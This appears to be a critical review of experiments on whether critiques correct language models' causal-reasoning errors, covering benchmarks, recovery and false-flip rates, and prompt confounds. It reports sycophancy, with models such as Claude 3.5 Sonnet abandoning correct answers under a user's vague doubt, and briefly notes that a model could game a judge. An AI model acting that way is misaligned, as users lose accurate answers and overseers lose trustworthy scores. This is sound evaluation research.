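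CLadder avoids the all-"no" problem. On a balanced sample of 500 of its questions, Chang and Geng found collapse rates between 31% and 48% across five models. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 500 questions is about 4 points, so we can't tell whether the worst model did better than guessing. Chang and Geng note that the rates are roughly three times those on CausalT5K and suggest that models can use less everyday knowledge on CLadder because its questions are abstract. They may be right, but a tendency to answer "no" would produce a similar gap. A model that always answered "no" would have a collapse rate of 0% on CausalT5K and 50% on CLadder.

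The scores can also be unstable. GPT-5.2 had a collapse rate of 3.7% in February 2026, but when Chang and Geng reran the same prompt and scoring program in April, the rate was about 99%. They suspect that the provider had changed the model behind the same name, and they compare results only within a run. The model's causal beliefs about medicine, sport and economics are unlikely to have all reversed in two months. A change in how readily it answers yes, or a fault in reading its answers, is a much simpler explanation.

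### Recovery and false flips

The *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after feedback, and the *false-flip rate* is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Here is how several kinds of model would score, on a test where the answer is always no and on a balanced test. (For the balanced test, assume that the model's right and wrong answers each divide evenly between yes and no.)

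| What the model does after feedback | Recovery, always "no" | False flips, always "no" | Recovery, balanced | False flips, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the correct belief | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Says no to everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses its previous answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers afresh, with an 80% chance of being right | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

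Neither a high recovery rate nor a low false-flip rate means much alone, because a model that reverses every answer has a perfect recovery rate and a model that ignores all feedback never flips. Using both measures identifies a model that always reverses its answers, but not one that always answers "no". If every correct answer on the test is "no", that model can't be distinguished from one that has learned the truth.

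The bottom row is another example of regression to the mean. If a model's answers vary between attempts, an experimenter who repeats only the questions it got wrong will see many of the answers become correct without any feedback. Chang and Geng reduce this variation by having the models always choose the most probable next word. But the follow-up prompt is worded differently from the original, and new wording alone can change an answer. Repeating the question in the new format without the critique would show how often this happens.

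Even good rates can add up to a loss. If a share *a* of answers is right at first, with recovery rate *r* and false-flip rate *f*, then giving feedback on every answer changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − af

Models usually start with far more right answers than wrong ones, so even a low false-flip rate can outweigh a much higher recovery rate. Chang and Geng report totals for 5,996 trials with structural critiques. The answer was right before and after the critique in 92.5% of trials, wrong both times in 3.9%, changed from wrong to right in 1.6%, and changed from right to wrong in 2.0%. The recovery rate was therefore 1.6/5.5, or 29%, and the false-flip rate was 2.0/94.5, or 2.1%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 94.5% to 94.1%. An experimenter can avoid this loss by giving feedback only on wrong answers, but that requires already knowing which answers are wrong.

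Showing that false flips are rare requires a large sample, and Chang and Geng use small ones. One of their comparisons reportedly uses 20 correct answers per model, so each flip should add 5 percentage points, but it includes rates of 0.5% and 8%, which 20 answers can't produce. In another experiment, some critiques caused no false flips in about 49 answers, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.9% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that starts with 87.5% of its answers right, as GPT-4 Turbo did, would lose as many correct answers as it would gain from a recovery rate of 41%.

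It also isn't clear where all of these correct answers came from. GPT-5.2 got only about ten of the 1,360 questions right in the April run, so most of the 49 correct answers used to test it for false flips can't have come from that run.

### Scoring the written reasoning

A model can reach a right answer from a wrong belief, so the next step is to score its reasoning. Chang and Geng extract a causal graph from each reasoning trace by listing every arrow stated in it. They can then compare that graph with a reference graph using *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of arrows in both graphs divided by the number in at least one.

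With the true warehouse graph as the reference (dock → colour, dock → falls), five possible traces would score as follows:

| Arrows in the trace | Shared | In either graph | Overlap | Would repainting help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour → falls | 0 | 3 | 0 | Yes (wrong) |
| falls → colour | 0 | 3 | 0 | No |
| dock → falls | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| dock → colour, dock → falls, colour → falls | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | Yes (wrong) |
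| dock → colour, dock → falls | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |

The trace that scores 0.67 would still lead the manager to buy blue paint, whereas the one that scores 0.5 would not. Overlap gives every arrow equal weight, but the question about repainting depends almost entirely on the arrow from colour to falls. If a critique got the model to mention the dock but not to drop that arrow, the score would rise from 0 to 0.67 and the mistake would remain. It would be more useful to record whether the model dropped the false arrow.

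Extraction also adds errors. In an audit of 50 traces, Chang and Geng found that the extraction caught 82% of the arrows in the traces (recall) and that 91% of the arrows it reported were really there (precision). Suppose that a set of traces contains 100 arrows, all of them correct. The extraction will find 82 and add about 8 that aren't there, for an overlap of 82/108, or 0.76. A perfect set of traces would lose about a quarter of its score. A critique could also raise the score merely by making a model state its causes more explicitly, because the arrows would be easier to find.

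Chang and Geng also use a language model to judge whether a trace shows rung collapse. They tested this on 102 scenarios that models had originally got wrong, with one judge that saw the scenario and another that didn't. The judge with the scenario flagged 37 cases and the other flagged 14, but both flagged only 4 of the same cases. If they had flagged that many at random, they would have overlapped on about 5. Chang and Geng conclude, plausibly, that the scenario makes the judge stricter because it can identify common causes, such as social class, that the extracted graph leaves out. The results also mean that the graph isn't enough to identify rung collapse without the scenario, and that a "collapse" score depends heavily on what the judge is shown.

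Even an accurate graph may not match the model's answers. Yamin and colleagues generated about 2,500 short stories from known causal chains. They asked models whether one event in each story caused another, and what the story's whole causal graph was. Three graduate students read 150 of the stories and recovered the right chain over 98% of the time, so the stories were clear enough. When a story mentioned effects before causes, GPT-4o often took the event mentioned first to be the cause. Answers read from its graph of the same story were about 50% more accurate than its direct answers. This advantage disappeared when the researchers showed GPT-4o both the story and its own graph.

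The same thing happened with stories that contradicted common sense, such as one in which a stressful job leads to lost sleep, lost sleep to euphoria, and euphoria to sharper thinking. GPT-4o could draw the chain as a graph, but its direct answers tended to follow what usually happens instead. Anyone who had scored only the graphs would have credited GPT-4o with a causal belief that it didn't use when answering. Yamin and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

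### Choosing answers by their reasoning

If a reasoning score measures sound causal thinking, it should help pick out correct answers to causal questions. Chang and Geng tested this with a score for how closely the structure of a reasoning trace matches a library of causal traces. Four models each attempted 132 cases several times. For each case, Chang and Geng chose the attempt with the highest score, and they compared the results with choosing at random. They did this for two versions of their set-up, giving eight comparisons.

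Seven of the eight showed no significant difference. In the eighth, with Llama 3.3 70B, choosing by score gave 71.2% correct answers and choosing at random gave 74.2%. The best possible choice of attempts would have given 86.4%. In one set-up, GPT-3.5 did better with its lowest-scoring attempts (72.7%) than with its highest-scoring ones (64.4%).

Chang and Geng prefer the reading in which reasoning quality and answer accuracy are independent, so that the score measures something real that can't be seen in the answers. They acknowledge that the score may instead contain no useful signal. They support their preferred reading by noting that better answers were available to choose from and that the GPT-3.5 result hints at a negative relationship. They describe this evidence as only directional, because the sample is small.

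The second reading, that the score is noise, seems at least as likely. The better answers show that a good score could have helped, but they are no evidence that this one measures anything. A model can be right by luck on any single question, but over 132 causal cases sound reasoning should produce more correct answers than unsound reasoning. If it doesn't, it is unclear what "sound" means here. New questions about interventions in the same scenario could help distinguish the two readings. Traces with high scores should be followed by better answers to these questions if the score measures a real causal belief, but not if it is noise.

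### Two questions about the same case

In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask the model for two answers that must be consistent with each other, and do not use its reasoning trace. In one of their puzzles, a host hands out candies at a party. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4, and Bill is happy if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy, or if he gets at least 10 himself.

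Suppose Anna gets 5 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 2. The factual question is whether Dave is happy, and he is. The counterfactual question is whether Dave would be happy if Anna weren't, and he would not be, so Anna's happiness is *necessary* for his. If Dave had received 11 candies, he would have been happy either way, and Anna's happiness would not have been necessary.

To correctly identify that one event was necessary for another, a model has to answer both the factual and the counterfactual question correctly. Separate error rates for the two questions don't measure how often it does. Suppose Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's at four parties. One model gets the factual question wrong at the first party and the counterfactual question wrong at the second. Another gets both wrong at the first party and makes no other mistakes. Each has an error rate of 25% on each type of question,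 but the first model is wrong about necessity at two parties and the second at only one.

Hüyük and colleagues therefore score the relationship case by case. If the cause and the effect both occurred, the case counts as "necessary" when the effect would have been absent without the cause, and as "not necessary" when it would have happened anyway. If either was absent, the case counts as "not applicable". The *necessity inconsistency rate* is the share of cases that the model's two answers put in the wrong category:

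N-IR = P(N̂ ≠ N)

N is the true category and N̂ is the one the model's answers imply. Scoring each case separately prevents errors from cancelling out. If Anna's happiness was necessary at half the parties, a model that swapped the two halves would get the overall rate of 50% right but have an N-IR of 100%.

Three similar rates cover the other combinations of cause and effect. *Sufficiency* covers cases with neither the cause nor the effect, and concerns whether the cause would have produced the effect. *Absent necessity* covers cases with the cause but not the effect, and *absent sufficiency* covers cases with the effect but not the cause. The average inconsistency rate is the mean of all four rates.

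This average needs careful reading. A wrong factual answer puts a case in the wrong category for two of the four rates, while a wrong counterfactual answer alone affects only one. It follows that

average inconsistency rate = ½ P(factual wrong) + ¼ P(factual right, counterfactual wrong)

The maximum inconsistency score is thus 0.5, not 1. A model that answered every factual question correctly and every counterfactual question incorrectly would score 0.25, which may seem too low for a complete failure to reason about interventions. The name "inconsistency" is also slightly misleading, because the score compares the model's answers with the truth. A model whose two answers about Dave are consistent with each other but false still counts as inconsistent.

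The measure comes closer to measuring a causal belief than a single answer does, and a model can't get a perfect score by always answering no. But it requires cases with a definite counterfactual answer. The candy puzzle has one because the numbers of candies determine it. Nobody could grade the same kind of question about a single package in the warehouse, where only the probabilities are known. Hüyük and colleagues also restrict the method to causes and effects that are either present or absent.

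### How deep a correction goes

A model may give the right pair of answers about Anna and Dave because it has practised that pair. A deeper change would carry over to questions the feedback didn't cover but whose answers follow from it. Hüyük and colleagues sort such questions by their place in the causal graph. For example, if hurry in a warehouse leads to rough handling, and rough handling leads to falls, a model that has learned both links should be able to work out that hurry leads to falls. They call this *inductive* generalisation. In *deductive* generalisation, the model works out one link from the other link and the overall effect of hurry. They also test whether learning about one effect of a cause helps with its other effects, and whether learning about one cause of an effect helps with its other causes.

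A test limited to the relationship a model practised can miss errors that training adds elsewhere. In tests using realistic problems about breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school mathematics, one method of training on paired questions cut errors on the practised relationship by 52%. But the trained model made about twice as many errors as before on other effects of the same cause.

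A model may fail to carry over what it learned because the new answer doesn't follow from it. Suppose that hurry can also make packages fall directly, without any rough handling. The overall effect of hurry on falls and its effect on handling then don't determine how much rough handling contributes to falls. Hüyük and colleagues found that this kind of generalisation became virtually impossible when there was such a direct effect. A fair test of depth must therefore use only questions whose answers follow from what the model learned. The "other effect" and "other cause" tests meet this requirement less strictly, because knowing that hurry causes falls doesn't establish whether it also causes late deliveries.

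Depth also includes resistance to pressure. If a model accepts that paint is harmless and then changes its answer when someone asks "Are you sure?", the first change was probably deference. But models also abandon some answers that were correct from the start. In Chang and Geng's small sample, GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers when asked if it was sure. We can reasonably expect corrected answers to survive only as often as originally correct ones. The pressure should include a bad argument as well as a bare challenge, because a model that gives in to any fluent critique would also have accepted the good critique that corrected it.

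How long a correction lasts also matters. The first version of Chang's paper measured only the immediate reply, and Chang notes that it didn't test whether a correction lasts or whether fixing an error in one subject prevents the same error in another. If the model's weights are frozen, a correction lasts only as long as something keeps supplying the critique. After training, the experimenter can check whether the correction has lasted by asking again in new conversations, and once more after the model has trained on something else.

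### What would count as a convincing correction

A test of whether a critique taught a model to look for common causes should use matched pairs of questions. For example, red paint might be harmless in one warehouse but make the shelves slippery in another, so repainting would help only in the second. A model that answers no to every question then scores 50%. At least two people should agree on the correct answer to each question before any model sees it.

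The critic should write without access to the correct answers, and the model should receive critiques of its right answers as well as its wrong ones. The experimenter should compare the results with those from three other conditions: only repeating the question, telling the model only that it was wrong, and giving it an equally long critique with no causal content. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of right answers become wrong, the experimenter would need to test 299 right answers and find that none do.

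After giving the feedback, the experimenter has to ask new questions. One could be about moving packages instead of painting shelves, and another about a hospital where the sickest patients get the newest drug. Some of the questions should have answers that the critique gives no reason to change. To support a claim that the model has learned, the experimenter should ask these questions in new conversations that don't include the critique, and then push back on the model's answers. A score for the reasoning trace could help explain the results if the experimenter has first shown that it predicts answers to questions like these.

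## Experiments that correct causal errors within a conversation

Chang and Geng tested directly whether a critique corrects causal errors better than a bare challenge does. They gave six models the CausalT5K questions, picked out the ones that each model got wrong, and tried two follow-up prompts on those wrong answers. One prompt asked the model whether it was sure. The other told the model that it had been wrong and gave it a critique. Newer models have since replaced all six. The recovery rates for four of them were:

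| Model | "Are you sure?" | "Incorrect", plus a critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 77.6% |

The other two models were Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude, which had too few wrong answers (about 12) for a useful comparison.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini changed their wrong answers in response to either prompt. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 kept most of theirs after the bare challenge but changed most of them after the critique. Chang and Geng call this *epistemic stubbornness*. They infer that as models get better at reasoning, feedback on outcomes stops working and feedback on reasoning becomes necessary. The GPT-5.2 row is weak evidence for this because its percentages match 12 and 38 recoveries out of only 49.

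### What the two prompts gave away

The treatment prompt also attributed the critique to a "senior auditor". As printed, it left out the model's earlier answer, which the control prompt repeated. A model in the treatment condition therefore got a signal that it had made an error, a critique and a reason to defer, with no earlier explanation in the prompt to stick to.

The error cue alone reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question. The critique often stated the answer as well, because it was CausalT5K's own explanation of why the claim fails. For the student who tried a study app after a bad quiz, the critique begins "Causal attribution is invalid because", so the model could correctly answer whether the claim is causally valid by copying the word "invalid".

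Chang and Geng acknowledge that these conditions favour a critique. In an appendix, they report an experiment that tests the parts of the treatment prompt separately.

### The error cue and the critique

This second experiment used six follow-up prompts. GPT-4o wrote the label-free critiques from only the scenario and the target model's reasoning trace. One kind discussed causes, and the other was similarly detailed but had no causal content. GPT-4 Turbo had 170 wrong answers to correct, and about 49 right answers were used to test each prompt for false flips. GPT-5.2 had about 1,350 wrong answers because it failed almost every question in the April run used here.

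| Follow-up prompt | GPT-4 Turbo: recovery | GPT-4 Turbo: false flips | GPT-5.2: recovery | GPT-5.2: false flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| "Incorrect", plus the benchmark's critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |
| Label-free causal critique | 55.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| Label-free non-causal critique | 34.5% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
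| "Incorrect", plus a label-free causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the two prompts from the main experiment are 35.9 points apart here. Telling the model that it was wrong, without a critique, accounts for 28.3 of those points, and the benchmark's critique adds the other 7.6. The error cue therefore probably caused most of the main experiment's effect for this model. For GPT-5.2, that effect does not appear here. "Are you sure?" recovered more of its wrong answers than any critique did and caused no false flips.

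The benchmark's critique seems to help more when the model's original answer was right. GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 30.6% of its right answers when told only that they were "incorrect", but 6.1% when the critique was added. The critique explains why the causal claim fails, and a model with a right answer has already rejected that claim. The model is therefore told that it was wrong and then given an argument that it was right. The lower rate may only mean that the model recognised that the argument supported its answer, not that a reasoned critique helps it recognise an unfair accusation.

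A label-free critique protects right answers less well. When Chang and Geng combined one with the word "incorrect", GPT-5.2 abandoned 27.1% of its right answers, barely less than the 30.0% it abandoned with no critique. When the same kind of critique came without that word, neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-4 Turbo abandoned any right answers. Across all the prompts with this error cue, GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 23 of 147 right answers and GPT-5.2 abandoned 35 of 147, compared with 3 of 147 and 0 of 146 across the prompts without it.

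### Accuracy when every answer gets feedback

On new questions, feedback has to follow right and wrong answers alike. With initial accuracy *a*, recovery rate *r* and false-flip rate *f*, the accuracy afterwards is

a′ = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

GPT-4 Turbo started with 87.5% of its answers right. Telling it "incorrect" after every answer would give

0.875 × 0.694 + 0.125 × 0.818 ≈ 0.71

so a prompt that recovers four wrong answers in five would lower accuracy by about 16 points. "Are you sure?" would give about 89%, the error cue with the benchmark's critique about 93%, and the label-free causal critique about 94%. The label-free critique comes out on top even though its recovery rate is 26 points below that of the bare error cue, because GPT-4 Turbo has seven right answers to lose for every wrong one it could fix.

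That ranking depends on the label-free critique having no false flips in 49 answers. Its true false-flip rate could be as high as 5.9% (the one-sided 95% upper limit), and at that rate it would give about 89%, the same as "Are you sure?". The critique recovered 95 of the 170 wrong answers with 0 false flips, and "Are you sure?" recovered 91 with 3. If the two prompts had the same false-flip rate, a difference in false flips at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. These figures don't show that the label-free critique works better for GPT-4 Turbo than "Are you sure?".

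### What causal content adds

Chang and Geng instead emphasise the comparison between causal and non-causal critiques. GPT-4 Turbo recovered 21.4 points more of its wrong answers with the label-free causal critique than with the non-causal one, and an earlier experiment with a critique matched for detail also favoured the causal critique (p = 0.006). They conclude that causal vocabulary produces the improvement in this model. GPT-5.2 recovered at nearly the same rate with either kind of critique.

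The non-causal critique is a problematic control because it did 19 points worse than "Are you sure?". A long critique that doesn't question an answer's causal claim may imply that the claim is fine. If so, the 21.4-point gap between the two critiques combines help from the causal critique with harm from the irrelevant one. The comparison does show that length and detail alone don't correct causal errors.

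Chang and Geng also compared their critique with standard ways of improving a model's answers, again on GPT-4 Turbo's 170 errors and without an error cue. *Self-consistency* has the model answer three times and takes the majority answer. *Best-of-N* keeps the answer the model is most confident in. In *Self-Refine*, the model criticises and revises its own work. GPT-4o judged whether each corrected trace still showed rung collapse.

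| Method | Recovery | Judged rung collapse | False flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 52.9% | 26.5% | 8.2% |
| Self-consistency | 30.8% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Best-of-N | 15.9% | 70.0% | 2.0% |
| Self-Refine | 14.8% | 55.0% | 2.0% |
| Non-causal critique | 37.9% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| Label-free causal critique | 64.1% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Here the causal critique does beat "Are you sure?", by 11.2 points. The text reports p < 0.0001 for every comparison in this table, but the table lists 0.013 for this one, which is weaker but still reasonable evidence of a real difference. A separate run of the same critique recovered 59.4%.

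Self-consistency is a useful baseline because it involves no feedback. Answering again three times turned 30.8% of the wrong answers into right ones, about the same share as asking "Are you sure?" did with GPT-4 Turbo in the main experiment. Some of the apparent response to a challenge may therefore be ordinary variation between attempts.

The column for rung collapse is harder to interpret. After the causal critique, 35.9% of the answers still accepted a claim that the answer key rejects. Chang and Geng counted every such answer as rung collapse in the main experiment, but here GPT-4o found rung collapse in only 4.1% of traces. At least 31.8% of the traces therefore reached the wrong answer by reasoning that GPT-4o no longer classed as correlational. After self-consistency, by contrast, GPT-4o's figure (63.3%) was close to the share of answers that were still wrong (69.2%). One explanation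 is that GPT-4 Turbo adopted the critique's vocabulary without changing its own conclusion. GPT-4o wrote the critiques in the six-prompt experiment, and if it also wrote them here, it was grading traces that repeated its own points.

A third experiment, which covered five models, produced the strongest results for critiques. It compared "Are you sure?" with a causal critique, and with a version of the critique that added an instruction to write out a causal graph before answering.

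| Model | Wrong answers | "Are you sure?" | Causal critique | Critique plus graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 207 | 57.0% | 96.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 105 | 32.4% | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 19.0% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,085 | 95.9% | 95.2% | 97.1% |

Gemini went from 34 recoveries to 84, too large an increase to be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost as much, whereas Llama and GPT-5.2 gained nothing. The causal critique had false-flip rates of up to 4.2% across the five models, so the zero rates in the six-prompt experiment don't always hold. Even with a false-flip rate of 4.2%, Gemini's overall accuracy would rise by about 2 points.

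Writing out a graph helped Gemini slightly but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 11.7 points, even though GPT-3.5 produced a readable graph every time. Chang and Geng think that writing the graph was a formatting exercise for GPT-3.5 and replaced its reasoning.

These false-flip rates are also less informative because the correct answer to every question is "no". A critic that looks for flaws in causal reasoning will usually argue against a causal claim, so a model that has already answered "no" has little reason to change its answer. Testing whether such critiques make a model too sceptical would require including valid causal claims.

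Some models already reject too many valid causal claims. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave five models 50 valid causal claims along with invalid ones. GPT-4 Turbo accepted all the valid claims, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 60% of them and Claude 3.5 Haiku 40%. A critique that encouraged more doubt would presumably lower these acceptance rates while raising the recovery rate on CausalT5K.

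### Results that change between runs

The control prompt is the same simple question throughout, so its recovery rate ought to be fairly stable. It isn't:

| Model | "Are you sure?", main experiment | "Are you sure?", other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 52.9%, 53.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 93.8%, 95.9% |

The idea of epistemic stubbornness came from the order of the models in the main experiment, where Gemini was the most compliant and GPT-5.2 was the most stubborn. In the five-model experiment, GPT-5.2 was by far the most compliant and Gemini was among the most stubborn. Because the order changed so much, there is little reason to believe that stronger models resist bare challenges more.

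GPT-5.2's change may be partly explained by which questions it got wrong. In February, its 49 wrong answers were on the questions it found hardest, while its 1,350 wrong answers in April covered nearly all the questions. If some fault was making it say yes in April, a second look could easily have produced the answer it would have given in February.

GPT-4 Turbo's results are harder to explain. The control's recovery rate rose by 22 points between runs, even though the model had about 170 wrong answers in both, and Chang and Geng used the same dated version and had it choose the most probable next word each time. Comparing results only within a run, as they do, doesn't remove the problem, because those comparisons also differ between runs. For GPT-4 Turbo, the full treatment beats "Are you sure?" by 59.1 points in the main experiment and by 35.9 in the six-prompt one. The label-free critique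 beats "Are you sure?" by 2.4 points in one run and by 11.2 in another.

The false-flip rates also differ between experiments. GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 sampled right answers when asked whether it was sure, but none in the six-prompt experiment. It is also uncertain which Claude model the main experiment tested. The first version of Chang's paper attributes the low 0.9% error rate to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one table but lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models tested, and the current version's appendix names Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

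### Errors that survive a critique

Chang and Geng examined 603 correction attempts on 267 questions to see which errors were easy to fix. The model recovered every time on 122 of the 147 questions with at least two attempts, including all 9 medical questions and all 39 from a curated set about history. The easy cases tended to involve a common cause or bias that the critique could name, so the model could add it to what it had already said. The difficult ones required the model to retract a step that was sound in itself.

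This fits the idea that critiques work by supplying a missing piece of the causal graph. In one example, Llama concluded that cities with more police have more crime because of the police. Llama then received a critique stating that population size and urbanisation affect both, and drew arrows from population to police and to crime. Those arrows were already in the critique, so the example shows that Llama could use the information, but not whether it would look for a common cause the next time.

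Sometimes a model repeats a criticism but keeps its conclusion. GPT-3.5 was given the criticism that a hospital had used a new treatment on its less severe cases. It restated the concern, but still concluded that the treatment "appears effective based on the observed data". Chang and Geng call this *dissonance*, meaning that the model can recognise the flaw but can't repair its own argument. Another of their examples is less convincing. GPT-4o accepted that national wealth could explain why countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, then concluded that the evidence weakly supported "a positive relationship". That may have been right, because a positive relationship can be a correlation without being causal.

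A model can also be right to resist correction. On two of the three questions that Chang and Geng flagged for doubtful labels, models recovered in only 2 of 6 attempts. On a question about quarantine and plague, they recovered in 1 of 4, and they cited a mechanism that the catalogue describes as valid. Chang's candidate for the hardest genuine case, a question about smoke alarms, requires the model to distinguish selection bias from confounding, and only 1 of 5 attempts succeeded.

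### Repeated critiques from a judge

All of these experiments end after one follow-up. Chang and Geng also ran a test in which a judge model read each trace, could reject it for faulty causal reasoning, and wrote a critique for the next attempt. The judge had no answer key and gave no error cue. This test is closer to how someone might use critiques in practice, when nobody yet knows the answer.

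They compared a well-specified version of this protocol with a deliberately mis-specified one. On 466 cases, accuracy differed by 7.7 points (p < 0.00001). A separate measure of how well each protocol discriminated between good and bad reasoning had looked promising on 132 cases, but the effect disappeared on the larger set. They instead base their support for the theory on the accuracy difference and the judge's ability to tell the two protocols apart.

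The judge's verdicts are weak evidence because the judge also runs the correction. It decides which traces to reject, and those rejections then count as evidence that the mis-specified protocol produces worse reasoning. A model could improve its score by learning what this judge accepts. The verdicts also depend heavily on the choice of judge. The rule for detecting rung collapse flagged 60–95% of attempts with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and 5–25% with a cheaper one. GPT-5.4-nano was also one of the four models under test, so it judged its own work for part of the experiment.

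Accuracy is measured against the answer key, so it avoids this circularity. If the critiques were helping, a model's last attempt should be right more often than its earlier ones. Chang and Geng report the accuracy of the last attempt and of an attempt picked at random from the same series, for four models in two set-ups. The last attempt did worse in six of the eight comparisons. Llama's last attempt was right 64.4% of the time, against 74.2% for the random pick. GPT-4o's figures were 78.0% and 81.1%. With 132 cases, these differences may well be noise, but they are no evidence that repeated critiques improved the answers.

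The 7.7-point difference also seems less reliable given how much accuracy varied between runs. Across three random seeds, GPT-4o's accuracy under the well-specified protocol ranged from 71.2% to 78.0%, and GPT-3.5's from 56.1% to 73.5%. Those runs used only 132 cases each, so they would vary more than runs on 466 cases.

### Giving way under pressure

A model that changes its answer after feedback may be deferring to the person who gave the feedback, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. Chang's paper on sycophancy tests this with 304 causal questions about interventions. After each answer, right or wrong, the models received a message like "I suspect you are wrong, rethink".

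| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recovery | False flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

When challenged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected all its errors but also changed so many correct answers to wrong ones that it lost more than two thirds of its accuracy. A test that challenged only its wrong answers would have shown a perfect recovery rate and missed this loss. GPT-3.5 was the only model whose accuracy improved, mainly because it had so many errors to correct.

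These false-flip rates are far higher than those for "Are you sure?". In Chang and Geng's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned none of 20 right answers, which would be practically impossible if its true rate were 75%. The comparison is rough because the questions and answer options differed. The wording probably matters, since "I suspect you are wrong" is an opinion about the answer, and a model that treats the user as reliable has some reason to act on it.

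Chang also had a simulated user argue for the flawed reasoning. Most models' answers barely changed, so a bad argument did less harm than a vague expression of doubt. (The paper's list of findings attributes the reversals to this kind of social pressure, which doesn't fit its results.) Perhaps a model can check a specific argument and reject it, but invents a fault in its own answer when given only a vague doubt.

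Chang noticed reasoning traces in which a model correctly identified a confounder and then declared the causal claim valid anyway. To catch these errors, Chang proposes a judge that never sees the correct answers and checks only whether the model's final label follows from its reasoning. When the judge finds a mismatch, the model gets a critique and tries again, with instructions to be more sceptical and to ignore the user's hints. It has up to five attempts. This can help when the model's reasoning is right but its answer is wrong. However, as Chang points out, a model that reasons wrongly but consistently will pass, so the method can't correct a false causal belief.

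GPT-5.2 had answered "conditional" to 92% of counterfactual questions, but did so less often under this procedure. GPT-3.5 kept failing the checks no matter how many times it retried. Chang doesn't separate the effect of the critique from the effects of the sceptical instructions and the more structured format, so feedback on reasoning may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Evidence from other kinds of question

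Every experiment described so far comes from a paper that Chang wrote or co-wrote. Other groups have studied feedback in conversation more broadly, though not on causal questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that when models reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback, their accuracy often fell. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Self-Refine's poor results on GPT-4 Turbo's causal errors are consistent with Huang's finding.

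Models can repair many flawed responses without feedback if they are told that a response needs improving. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested a large and a small model on improving flawed responses, with and without feedback on the flaw. On 2,000 responses that the researchers had corrupted, the large model succeeded 86.3% of the time without feedback and 95.6% with it, while the small model's rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%. On 1,000 more natural examples, feedback raised the rate from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Feedback helped in every case, but without the no-feedback condition, the experiment would have attributed to feedback many repairs that the models could make alone.

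*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the comparison that Chang and Geng's main experiment should have made. A model had up to ten attempts, and after each wrong answer it received either the message "The answer is wrong!" or a critique explaining what was wrong with its solution. Both conditions reveal the error, so any difference between them comes from the critique. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the strongest critiques, with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter then removed the final answer from these critiques.

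The critiques made a large difference on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Three Llama models ended up 27 to 33 points more accurate with critiques than with "wrong" alone. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7 to 13 points. In the six-prompt experiment on causal questions, by comparison, a critique added at most about 8 points to recovery once the model knew it was wrong. This pattern makes sense. "Wrong" settles a yes-or-no question, narrows a multiple-choice question a little, and leaves hundreds of possible answers to a question from AIME. A yes-or-no test of causal reasoning therefore gives a critique very little room to prove its worth, and questions that ask *which* common cause explains a pattern, or how large an effect would be, would give it more. (The AIME critiques also had more to pass on, since they could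 lead a model through every step but the last.)

Even so, the models didn't fully use the feedback they received. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each model would reach if it took in all its feedback. After ten attempts, the best models were still 15–25% below this ceiling on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to apply clear and accurate feedback. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo kept 18% of its wrong answers to yes-or-no questions after being told they were incorrect. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more responsive.

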